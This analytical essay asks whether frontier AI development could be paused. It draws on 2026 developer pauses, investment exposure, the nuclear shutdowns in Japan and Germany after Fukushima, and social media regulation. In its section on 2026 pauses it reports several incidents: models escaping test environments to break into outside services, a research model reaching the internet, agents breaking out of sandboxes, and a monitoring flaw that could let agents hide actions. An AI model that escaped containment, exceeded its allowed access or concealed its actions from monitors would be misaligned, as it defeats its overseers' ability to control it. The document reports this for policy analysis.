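Users do have some interest in the next model. A company may have announced a product that needs a better model, and a security team may worry that attackers will get newer models from a developer that hasn't paused. But postponing a product usually costs less than losing a service already in use, and the security team's problem arises only if the pause doesn't cover every developer.

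### Owners and lenders

The usual reply is that the people who finance AI depend on the next model, even if users do not. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that companies such as Google and Microsoft spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77 percent more than in 2025.

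Investors have put similar faith in the developers. Anthropic joined the stock market on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). In September, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Investors who buy at these prices are partly paying for profits they expect from models that have not been trained yet.

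The exposure extends to people who have never thought of themselves as AI investors. AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) appeared within days of Amodei's September call for a slowdown, as investors weighed what one might cost. It described optimism about AI as the main driver of stock market gains over the previous year, and said this optimism had kept valuations very high despite a war and surging energy prices. A long pause could therefore hurt voters who are saving for a pension.

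The economic harm from pausing new models would depend mainly on how long the pause lasted. If financing costs 10 percent a year, $725 billion of investment costs about $1.4 billion a week to carry, or roughly $8 billion over six weeks and $145 billion over two years. These figures assume that everything the money bought would stand idle, but much of it would keep running existing models. They also leave out the value the chips would lose as they aged.

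Financial dependence on AI develops before users' dependence, because investors pay for data centres before customers fill them. A pause can therefore cost owners a lot even while most businesses make little use of AI, so the slow diffusion that Narayanan and Cowen expect does not guarantee a cheap pause. Slow diffusion might also mean that investors lose their money anyway, in which case a pause would bring the loss forward.

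A government rescue would move some of these losses to taxpayers. Investors who expected a rescue would have less to fear from a pause, but the government would have more reason not to order a pause if it expected to pay for the rescue. Expecting a rescue could also encourage companies to borrow more, which would make the rescue more expensive. A public promise not to bail out AI companies would discourage that borrowing only if lenders believed it, and they might not if the stock market had come to depend on the companies' survival.

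Developers might also gain from a pause. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article first published by The Conversation, points out that laboratories have spent enormous sums on existing models and need to earn the money back. A pause would let them concentrate on profits for a while. It might also delay stricter laws, and expensive safety standards could keep out smaller competitors.

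Anthropic's investors seem to have taken the delay of its next model calmly. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 7 percent at the opening after Amodei announced the delay. If shareholders could not tolerate any delay, the price should have fallen. But the rise could also be explained by excitement over weekend rumours that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. The company had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought they were overblown. One morning's price is also weak evidence of how shareholders would react to a two-year pause.

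### What developers stopped in 2026

The fifth premise of the entrenchment argument is that decision-makers do not stop when the exit cost is high. Developers faced several decisions in 2026 that tested this premise, and in some cases they did stop.

| Developer and date | Warning sign | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Break-ins during a test; signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, including the largest planned run | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Smaller training runs and customer products |
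| Anthropic, July–August | Break-ins during tests | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Sales of Claude |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model gained limited internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Sales of existing models |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Worse results in safety tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra followed after 50 days | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
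| Anthropic, November | No specific incident | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Current models and smaller research runs |

The summer pause came after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had also found that Astra might have reached the company's critical threshold for hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

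OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from doing research in which they could execute code. It then halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy. The largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August, when OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI restarted that run ten days later and released Astra in early September.

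OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company bore the cost and delays itself, while its work on products for customers continued.

The September pause was shorter but broader, since it also covered OpenAI's own use of its frontier models. A research model had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. Before restarting, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research environments. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

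OpenAI judged for itself when it was safe to resume, and it announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after the pause ended. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

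GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a halted release. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI stopped the rollout on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. The model had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). OpenAI had planned to launch it soon, at its annual developer conference. It gave up more by stopping then than it would have by cancelling a launch nobody expected, so this is fairly good evidence that OpenAI will forgo some sales for safety.

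OpenAI soon resumed releasing models, however. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use, and six days later it began adding a version of Sol to ChatGPT.

Anthropic took its summer measures after a review of 141,000 test runs found that Claude had broken into three organisations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. According to the Anadolu Agency, the models involved included Mythos 5, which selected customers could already use. This is the only case in the table where the warning sign clearly concerned a model in service, and the company changed its tests and training rather than withdrawing the model. That may have been sensible, because the break-ins happened in badly configured tests. The entrenchment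 argument would also predict this response, so the case cannot show which explanation is right.

The November delay is unusual because no failure prompted it. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights better and improve alignment, and it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue and will make up part of the lost time. Amodei says the company may extend the delay if its security is not good enough by January. As of early December, the delayed training had not begun.

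### How much these pauses test

The pauses rule out the simplest version of the fifth premise, that commercial pressure makes any stop impossible. OpenAI stopped training while it was raising money, and Anthropic delayed its next model less than two weeks after going public. But Google and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their models during tests, so the pauses at two companies don't represent the whole industry.

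None of the pauses made customers give up a model they were already using, so they are poor evidence about whether a developer would withdraw a model that hospitals or banks relied on. They do count against the claim that wide use of existing models makes it impossible to pause new ones, at least for pauses of a few weeks.

The pauses were also short partly because the faults seemed repairable. An engineer can close a gap in a test environment and then check the fix by trying to break through again. If researchers found that a model was deceiving its overseers, and nobody knew how to train that out, there would be no obvious date for restarting. The pause might last years, and financial costs that are tolerable for six weeks would become much harder to bear.

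Stopping a release may do less than it appears to if the company keeps using the model. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarizes an Axios investigation that drew on conversations with more than two dozen people. According to staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, some unreleased models are more capable and harder to control, and may never reach the public. One option under discussion was to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories, though Anthropic says this does not eliminate the risk. A developer would lose the revenue from such a model but could still use it to speed up research on the next one, the use that worries Cotra most.

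### Rivals and China

Developers mostly cite competitors when explaining why they cannot simply stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. Two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that a coordinated slowdown would allow more time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead. In an earlier interview, he also complained that many trillions of dollars of capital were lined up against him when he proposed even slight restraint.

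Competition and financial dependence can both make a pause expensive, but they predict different reactions to an agreement. Let F be the monthly cost of idle chips and debt payments that new revenue was meant to cover, and R the monthly profit that a developer loses to rivals who keep going. A pause of m months then costs the developer

(F + R) × m.

Suppose F is $200 million a month and R is $800 million. A two-month pause costs a developer $2 billion if it stops alone. An agreement that stops every rival too would eliminate R, the loss from competition, and cut the cost to $400 million. If F were $800 million and R were $200 million, the same agreement would still leave a cost of $1.6 billion, and the developer would have reason to resist it.

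If competition is the main obstacle to pausing, developers would probably pause alone only briefly and ask for joint rules before pausing for longer. If financial dependence is the main obstacle, they would probably resist joint rules too, and investors would probably punish delays even when every company accepts them.

So far their behaviour is more consistent with competition. The pauses OpenAI and Anthropic made on their own lasted weeks, and both companies want any larger slowdown to include their rivals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a shared limit on capability until developers can monitor their models better, though no company has agreed to one. Amodei wants limited exemptions from competition law so that developers can cooperate on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

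The request for exemptions is reasonable. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the fear of antitrust action may deter American laboratories from cooperating even when cooperation would clearly benefit the public. An agreement to delay new products can look a lot like a cartel. But until a government permits such agreements, developers can call for one without having to show that they would keep it.

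Their stated motives are also weak evidence. A chief executive may prefer to blame China because that sounds patriotic, while blaming lenders could frighten them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces part of the argument to a US commission that warned in 2021 about China's plans for AI and called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and later a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, chaired the commission, and many of its members came from the industry. They had something to gain from the warning, though it could still be correct.

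### Whether China prevents a pause

American companies could pause much more easily if they did not have to wait for China. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China and that its advantage is growing. *America First*, a post in the newsletter mtslive, claims that only the United States can produce a frontier model and asks whether the country could therefore slow down alone.

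If these writers are right, the rivalry that matters most is between American companies, and Congress could address it with a law that binds all of them at once. Anthropic agrees that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, but concludes that they must keep it and avoid helping China catch up. Such a lead can justify a pause of some length, since a country that is well ahead can lose some ground and still be ahead. It is hard to say how long, because a tenfold advantage in chips does not correspond to a known number of months.

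In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz suggests a more direct way to find out what is stopping Amodei, which is to ask whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Mowshowitz suspects he would not. If that is right, competition is only part of the explanation, but the rest need not be financial dependence. Amodei might think that the benefits of continuing outweigh risks he considers manageable, in which case he would carry on even without investors to satisfy.

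The two obstacles also reinforce each other. Companies borrow and build so much partly because they fear that a rival will do it first. An agreement reached before the money was spent could avoid much of the debt, but a later one would remove only the rivals' advantage, and the companies would still owe their lenders.

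## Japan's and Germany's reactor shutdowns after Fukushima

The pauses of 2026 lasted a few weeks, and no customer lost a service. Japan and Germany gave up far more after the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011. Japan, which had been getting about 30 percent of its electricity from nuclear power, stopped every reactor within 14 months. Germany shut almost half of its nuclear plants immediately and decided to close the rest by 2022. Homes, hospitals and factories relied on nuclear power around the clock, so the shutdowns count against any claim that people never stop using a technology built into their infrastructure.

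### How Japan's reactors stopped

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake sent a tsunami 13 to 15 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The water cut the power that kept the reactors cool, several cores melted, and large amounts of radioactive material escaped within days (He and Tanaka, *Energy Saving May Kill*, 2023). Japan had 54 reactors at the time, 37 of them running (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, 2021).

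The rest of the fleet stopped in stages. According to He and Tanaka, the government ordered the early closures, in areas at high risk of earthquakes, and gradually suspended the other reactors as public concern grew. Nobody had to order the whole fleet off at once, because reactors regularly stop anyway for inspection and refuelling.

A reactor that stops for inspection normally restarts within a few months. One at the Genkai plant stopped on 30 June 2026 and restarted on 27 October, according to Fukuoka Now's *Genkai reactor 3 restarts after inspection*. After Fukushima, reactors that stopped for inspection stayed off. They needed new safety approval before they could restart and, by convention, the consent of local leaders. A reactor at Mihama stopped for a routine inspection and did not run again for ten years, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026). When a reactor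 at Tomari stopped in May 2012, Japan had no nuclear power for the first time in 42 years.

After the accident, reactors stayed off by default. Anyone who wanted to close one had previously had to overcome its owner and the officials who supported it, but now running one required several agreements, and a single refusal or delay kept it shut. The political bias towards existing arrangements that Pierson describes now worked against an established technology, because a reactor stayed off if an unsure politician did nothing.

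The one early exception was at Ōi, where two reactors restarted in July 2012 after Japan had gone two months without nuclear power. They ran until September 2013, and Japan then had no nuclear power for almost two years.

The government set up the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012, and new standards on natural disasters and terrorism followed in July 2013. By then the fleet had already stopped once, so Japan did not need the new regulator to halt its reactors, but the regulator helped keep them off by making shutdown a more formal default.

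### What the shutdown cost Japan

Power companies replaced the lost electricity mostly by importing more fuel and restarting old coal, gas and oil plants. The share of electricity from fossil fuels rose from 62 to 88 percent in four years. Neidell and colleagues cite a government estimate that replacing nuclear power cost an average of 3.1 trillion yen a year from 2011 to 2014, or 0.65 percent of Japan's economic output.

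Carbon emissions also rose. If fossil plants emitted as much per unit of electricity as before, generating the average unit of Japanese electricity produced about 42 percent more carbon dioxide (88 / 62 = 1.42). Total emissions from electricity rose by less because people used less electricity.

Household electricity prices rose everywhere, but by different amounts.

| Region | Nuclear share of electricity, 2010 | Price rise, January 2011 to December 2014 |
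|---|---|---|
| Hokkaido | 44% | 33% |
| Kansai | 44% | 29% |
| Tokyo | 28% | 38% |
| Chugoku | 3% | 15% |
| Okinawa | 0% | 14% |

Okinawa had no reactors, so its 14 percent price rise must have had other causes, such as the high price of oil. Subtracting that rise from the other figures, as a rough correction, leaves about 24 percentage points for Tokyo. Prices rose less in Shikoku than in Hokkaido, though both had relied on nuclear power about equally, because Shikoku switched mostly to coal while Hokkaido burned more oil.

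### Deaths from using less electricity

Most Japanese homes use electricity for heating and cooling, so expensive electricity can be dangerous. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi looked for this effect in monthly data from Japan's 21 largest cities between 2007 and 2014. Each region had a single power company, which needed government permission to raise household prices. Regional prices moved almost together before the accident, then jumped at different times and by different amounts. This let the economists compare cities with different price rises while controlling for each city's usual seasonal pattern and for national trends.

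They found that a 10 percent price rise cut household electricity use by about 3 percent, with a delay of up to two months, probably because people learn the price from their bills. Then they tested whether cold weather killed more people when electricity was expensive. Leaving out the terms for other temperatures and local conditions, their model is

log(M) = α × T + λ × T × log(P) + other terms

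where M is a city's monthly death rate, T is the number of hours below freezing over two months, and P is the price of electricity. If λ is positive, the same cold weather causes more deaths when prices are higher. Neidell and colleagues found a positive λ for temperatures below 0°C and no significant effect in hot weather. The result held when they left out the northern regions, where more homes use kerosene or gas heaters.

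They calculated from this that higher prices caused about 320 deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. The cities hold 28 percent of Japan's population, so the national total would be more than 4,500 deaths over the same period if the rest of the country has similar weather and people there respond to prices in the same way.

That is a strong assumption, because freezing weather varies greatly by region. The sampled city in Hokkaido had about 2,011 hours below freezing a year, while the sampled cities in the Tokyo region averaged 43. The death toll also appears to be based on the whole price rise, although Okinawa's experience suggests that the shutdown caused only part of it.

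Neidell and his co-authors conclude that higher electricity prices killed more people than the accident did. They cite an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projection of 130 from radiation, for a total of 1,362. They calculate that higher prices caused 1,280 deaths in the sampled cities, slightly fewer than the accident, so their conclusion depends on extrapolating to the whole country.

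Even if the larger figure is right, the shutdown was not necessarily a mistake. The accident's victims would have died whether or not Japan closed its other reactors. The shutdown could only prevent another accident, so judging it requires estimating how likely and how bad that accident would have been. An earlier draft, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), suggested that ceasing nuclear production "caused more harm than good", but the introduction to the published version omits that claim.

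He and Tanaka give a different explanation of how the shutdown caused deaths. They find that price rises explain only 10 to 30 percent of the fall in electricity use, and attribute most of it to government campaigns. To avoid blackouts, the government set targets for cutting summer use by as much as 15 percent in some regions. It advised households to use fans instead of air conditioners, or to set air conditioners to 28°C. Following the advice was voluntary, but 71 percent of respondents in one survey of the Tokyo area said they had raised the temperature setting on their air conditioners.

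He and Tanaka compare regions with different targets and estimate that the campaigns led to about 7,710 premature deaths a year, mainly on very hot days. That is nearly seven times the annual average implied by the other paper's national figure. The other paper isolates the effect of prices, while He and Tanaka measure the whole response to the campaigns, but the gap still shows how uncertain the toll is.

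If He and Tanaka are right, much of the harm came from how Japan managed the shortage. The government could have closed the reactors and still urged elderly people to keep their air conditioners on. The harm from a shutdown therefore depends partly on choices people make after they decide on it.

### Germany's phase-out

Germany passed a law in 2002 to end nuclear power by limiting how long its reactors could run. A later government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision after Fukushima. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, during an energy crisis and a few months later than planned.

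The 2011 decision thus revived an old plan that had supporters, and companies had expected closures for years. Germany is therefore weaker evidence than Japan that a disaster alone can stop an entrenched technology, and better supports the idea that a plan made in calmer times can survive an attempt to abandon it.

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) provides the leading estimate of the cost. It uses hourly power plant records and machine learning to estimate how the electricity system changed when reactors closed. Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The estimated social cost was €3 billion to €8 billion a year, or roughly €40 to €100 per person in Germany, mostly from deaths caused by local air pollution.

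Their earlier working paper, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), put the cost higher, at about $12 billion a year, a figure people still quote. It attributed over 70 percent of the cost to 1,100 extra deaths a year, according to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). That is more than $7.5 million per death, so the total depends heavily on the value economists assign to a life. If the 2002 law would have closed many of the same reactors anyway, the decision after Fukushima caused only part of the cost.

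Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. Some Germans would reply that a small chance of making a region uninhabitable should count for more than its expected cost. But if the economists are right, Germany stopped when the expected harm from continuing was smaller than the cost of stopping. The entrenchment argument predicts the opposite mistake, continuing for too long.

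One reason may be that few people noticed the harm. Nobody can tell which deaths from lung or heart disease were due to the extra coal. *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*, a report on the working paper by the industry outlet World Nuclear News, adds that higher electricity prices raised most producers' profits while consumers paid more. The harm was therefore spread thinly over millions of people. By contrast, a firm that loses an AI system it relies on will notice within the hour and know whom to blame.

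### How nuclear power came back in Japan

Japan restarted its first reactor under the new standards in August 2015, at Sendai in the south-west. Nine had restarted by the end of 2018 and fourteen by the end of 2024. In January 2026 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which had run Fukushima Daiichi, restarted the fifteenth, a reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant that had been shut down for 13 years and 10 months.

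Cost helped to bring the reactors back. Reactors are expensive to build but cheap to run, as Neidell and colleagues point out, so each month that a usable reactor stood idle, its owner was paying for fuel it could have avoided buying. The order of the restarts also fits this explanation. Kansai, Shikoku and Kyushu had each got at least 39 percent of their electricity from nuclear power, and the first twelve reactors to restart were all in those regions. These reactors were also far from Fukushima and of a different design from the ones that melted down, which probably made approval easier. Hokkaido is an exception, since it had been as dependent on nuclear power as Kansai but its Tomari plant is not due to restart until 2027.

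Japan's government also changed its nuclear policy. In its 2014 energy plan, it promised to reduce dependence on nuclear power as far as possible. A 2023 law, meant to secure the power supply and cut carbon emissions, let reactors run for more than 60 years. In the February 2025 plan, the government dropped its earlier promise and called for making the most of existing plants, partly because it expected AI data centres to need more electricity. In July 2026 the government announced a policy of replacing two to five reactors by the 2040s.

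Even so, the return has been slow. According to Power Technology's *Japan’s nuclear restarts hit waste management and licensing hurdles, says GlobalData* (2026), nuclear plants produced 101 terawatt-hours in 2025. That is roughly a tenth of Japan's electricity. The consultancy GlobalData expects only 123 terawatt-hours in 2035.

The safety process can still stop a restart. In January 2026 it emerged that Chūbu Electric Power had falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant. The regulator later said the company had tried to cover up evidence, and in September Chūbu withdrew its application to restart two reactors there. In November TEPCO delayed the restart of a second reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa because of a construction problem (Paraskova, *Japan’s Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*, 2026).

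A withdrawn AI model would be much easier to bring back than a shut-down reactor. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the day after the government lifted its controls. This makes withdrawal less frightening for a developer, because a mistaken withdrawal is easy to undo. But pressure to restore the model could also succeed long before anyone has dealt with the danger.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

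Japan and Germany shut down nuclear reactors but still had electricity from other sources. The closest equivalent for AI is withdrawing some models while others keep running, as the Pentagon did with Claude. Giving up all AI would be a bigger step unless people could still do the work themselves.

For now, people can still do most of the work that AI does, so in that sense AI has a substitute, as nuclear power did. But Japan had old power plants that were idle and ready to run, whereas few employers keep spare staff in case they lose access to AI.

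Reactors were also easy to find. Japan's 54 reactors were at fewer than 20 sites, and an owner could not run one in secret for long. The same is partly true of AI, because training a frontier model takes a large data centre, but nobody can track down every copy of a model whose weights are public.

AI mostly lacks a licensing body that can refuse permission to operate. The US government used export controls instead to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. AI also lacks the regular inspection shutdowns that made Japan's shutdown so easy to carry out. A reactor has to shut down for inspection and stays off until someone decides to restart it, whereas a deployed model keeps running until someone decides to turn it off. Pause triggers set in advance could partly fill these gaps, but developers or governments would have to create them.

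Competition was a smaller obstacle for Japan's power companies than it is for AI developers. Each household could buy electricity from only one company, so a company that closed its reactors did not lose household customers to a rival. The company could also ask the government to let it raise prices. If only one AI developer withdrew its best model, it would have neither protection.

Accidents and cover-ups had been eroding trust in Japan's nuclear industry since the 1990s, and Fukushima revived the anti-nuclear movement. Public opposition mattered partly because a governor who shared it, or answered to voters who did, could hold up a reactor restart. AI has opponents too, but no local politician has similar power over a model that runs on servers elsewhere.

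AI has also had no disaster comparable to Fukushima, which forced people to leave their homes. The break-ins of 2026 did not. Such a disaster can change policy far from where it happens. Germany closed reactors after Fukushima even though they were not at risk from a tsunami. A danger that builds gradually, or that only specialists can see in test results, may never create the same pressure to stop.

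## Social media: harm recognised after wide adoption

Social media, if its critics are right, slowly harmed people who had chosen to use it, whereas Fukushima forced governments to decide within days. Social media is therefore a useful test of the premise that warning signs come after a technology is already hard to give up.

### A billion users before the first warnings

| Year | Number of users | Evidence of harm | Binding rules |
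|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Facebook passes 1 billion a month | | |
| 2013 | | A small study links Facebook use to lower wellbeing | |
| 2017 | Facebook passes 2 billion | Psychologist Jean Twenge blames smartphones for teenage depression | |
| 2021 | Facebook has about 2.9 billion | Newspapers publish internal Facebook research | A British design code for children's online services takes full effect |
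| 2023 | Facebook passes 3 billion | US Surgeon General issues a warning | |
| 2025 | All platforms together have about 5.2 billion | | Australia bars under-16s from holding accounts |

In a 2013 study, Ethan Kross and colleagues texted 82 young adults five times a day for two weeks and found that the more participants used Facebook, the worse they felt afterwards. Governments were unlikely to restrict an industry because of one study this small, and Facebook already had more than a billion users.

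A US law of 1998 requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting data on children under 13. Most platforms therefore set 13 as their minimum age, but they did little to check users' ages. According to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, many services in early 2024 still only asked new users to state their age.

The Wall Street Journal used the 2021 documents to reveal that Facebook knew Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls, according to an Associated Press report in The Journal. Facebook's researchers had concluded by 2019 that Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that this figure covered only girls who already had such problems. The researchers' warning, which was not public, came late, since Instagram had reached a billion users in 2018.

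The order of events therefore fits the premise, but partly for a reason that may not apply to AI. Some of the harm that critics describe can arise only once nearly everyone uses the product. A teenager cannot feel left out of a platform that none of her friends have joined, so nobody could have observed that harm in a small trial. Developers can, however, catch some dangerous behaviour in AI models before release, as they did with several of the break-ins of 2026.

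### The price of leaving alone

Economists have measured how much people depend on social media by paying them to give it up. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked 2,743 Facebook users how much money they would want for deactivating their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The median answer was about $100. The economists randomly assigned those who asked for less than $102 to either deactivate or keep their accounts.

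The people who left Facebook spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Their wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to roughly the 54th. Afterwards they used Facebook less than those who had stayed, and asked for less money to give it up again.

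Their first answers therefore probably overstated what they would lose. The same may be true of the programmers who refused to work without AI in METR's experiment. But the Facebook study excluded the people who asked for the most money, so it shows little about the most attached users.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) also asked more than 1,000 US college students what they would pay for everyone around them to leave TikTok or Instagram. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told the students that they would later draw a price at random and make a real offer to those whose answers implied they would accept it. *Product market traps in social media* (2026) gives the following average amounts.

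| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users want this much to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Users want this much if the researchers also ask other students to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Users would pay this much for all participating students to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Users and non-users together would pay this much for the same thing | $43 | $9 |

Students stay on TikTok because leaving alone would be worse for them. The average user would pay $24 for a month on a campus without TikTok. If that month is valued at zero, a month on TikTok with everyone else is worth −$24. Leaving alone is worth $55 less than staying, or −$79. Each student can choose only between −$24 and −$79, and so keeps the app.

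The exit cost is therefore $55 for a student who quits TikTok alone, while students who quit together each gain $24. In the earlier example of two competing technologies, stuck users had to move together to something better, but these students would be better off on average if they all quit and replaced TikTok with nothing.

Users who wanted the platform gone most often stayed for fear of missing out, which 76 percent of those on Instagram and 40 percent of those on TikTok gave as their main reason. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that this gives companies a perverse incentive, because they can attract users by making life worse for people who stay away. TikTok, for instance, hides comments from people without an account.

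The averages hide a lot of disagreement. Only 46 percent of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's presence, so most did not want to pay to remove it. For TikTok the figure was 60 percent, yet only 33 percent of its users said they would prefer a world without it. Some of those who put a negative value on TikTok may have wanted a month off rather than a permanent ban. The sample consisted entirely of college students, and some of the economists have founded a company, Nomo, that organises group breaks from social media.

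### The dispute over harm to adolescents

Psychologists disagree about how much social media harms adolescents. Twenge and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt think it has done great damage. They point out that depression and self-harm among American teenagers, especially girls, began rising in the early 2010s, as smartphones and social media became part of daily life. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Haidt argues that the spread of these technologies was the main cause, and that other countries saw similar changes.

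Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski are among the leading sceptics. In 2019 Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their wellbeing, which corresponds to a very weak correlation of about 0.06. Odgers, reviewing Haidt's book in *Nature*, argued that the research does not support his claim of a mass rewiring of childhood. She thinks that young people who are already struggling may use social media more, which would produce a correlation even if the platforms did no harm.

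Haidt and Twenge reply that the 0.4 percent figure combines social media with television and games, and girls with boys. The link is stronger for girls who use social media heavily. Haidt also argues that studies of individuals miss harm to the whole group, because a girl who quits alone still has friends who spend their evenings online. The student experiment makes this more plausible, since leaving alone was much worse than leaving together, but it does not show how large the effect on mental health is.

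Some of the better causal evidence comes from Facebook's early days, when the company opened the site to one American college after another. In a 2022 study, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared these colleges and found that students' mental health got worse after Facebook arrived. This supports Haidt's argument, but it concerns college students twenty years ago using a much simpler product.

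According to CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban*, the Surgeon General's 2023 advisory warned that more than three hours of social media use a day can double children's risk of problems such as depression and anxiety. The research behind that figure followed children without assigning them to use more or less social media, so it cannot fully rule out Odgers's explanation.

This dispute limits what the history can show about entrenchment. If the harm is small, or if officials could reasonably doubt it, waiting to regulate was a sensible response to weak evidence. Another possible explanation for the delay is that, since 1996, American law has shielded platforms from most liability for what their users post. Slow regulation would be good evidence of entrenchment only if officials accepted that a platform was dangerous and still did not regulate it.

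### The TikTok law

The US government came close to doing that with TikTok, although its worry was espionage and propaganda. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's US business by 19 January 2025. If it didn't sell, app stores and hosting companies would have to stop supporting the app, which about 170 million Americans used. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously two days before the deadline.

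US users lost access to TikTok for less than a day. Donald Trump then took office, told the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and extended the delay several times. In January 2026 a joint venture led by American and other non-Chinese investors took over the US business, leaving ByteDance with just under 20 percent.

Trump's delay in enforcing the TikTok law is some of the best evidence in the social media story that wide use protects a product. Congress had found the app dangerous and the courts had upheld the law, but the president still did not want to take the app away from its users. He also had other reasons to delay. He credited TikTok with helping him win over young voters, and the app was a useful bargaining chip in trade talks with China. The law also aimed at a sale, which eventually happened, so the delay did not completely defeat its purpose.

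India had already blocked TikTok in June 2020, after a deadly border clash with China, when the app had around 200 million Indian users. Many of them moved to Instagram and YouTube. The government may have been able to block such a widely used app because rivals were ready to replace it and the public strongly supported acting against China.

### Australia's under-16 rule

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required large platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The companies face fines, but children and parents do not. The regulator, eSafety, reported in *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026) that the companies had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December.

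The effect on children was much smaller than that number suggests. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares surveys of children aged 10 to 15 from just before the rule and about three months after it. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. Overall use, including browsing without an account, fell less, from 85.9 to 81.5 percent of children, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

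An independent study in *The BMJ* was even less encouraging. Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 people aged 12 to 17, and Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban* reports that more than 85 percent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months.

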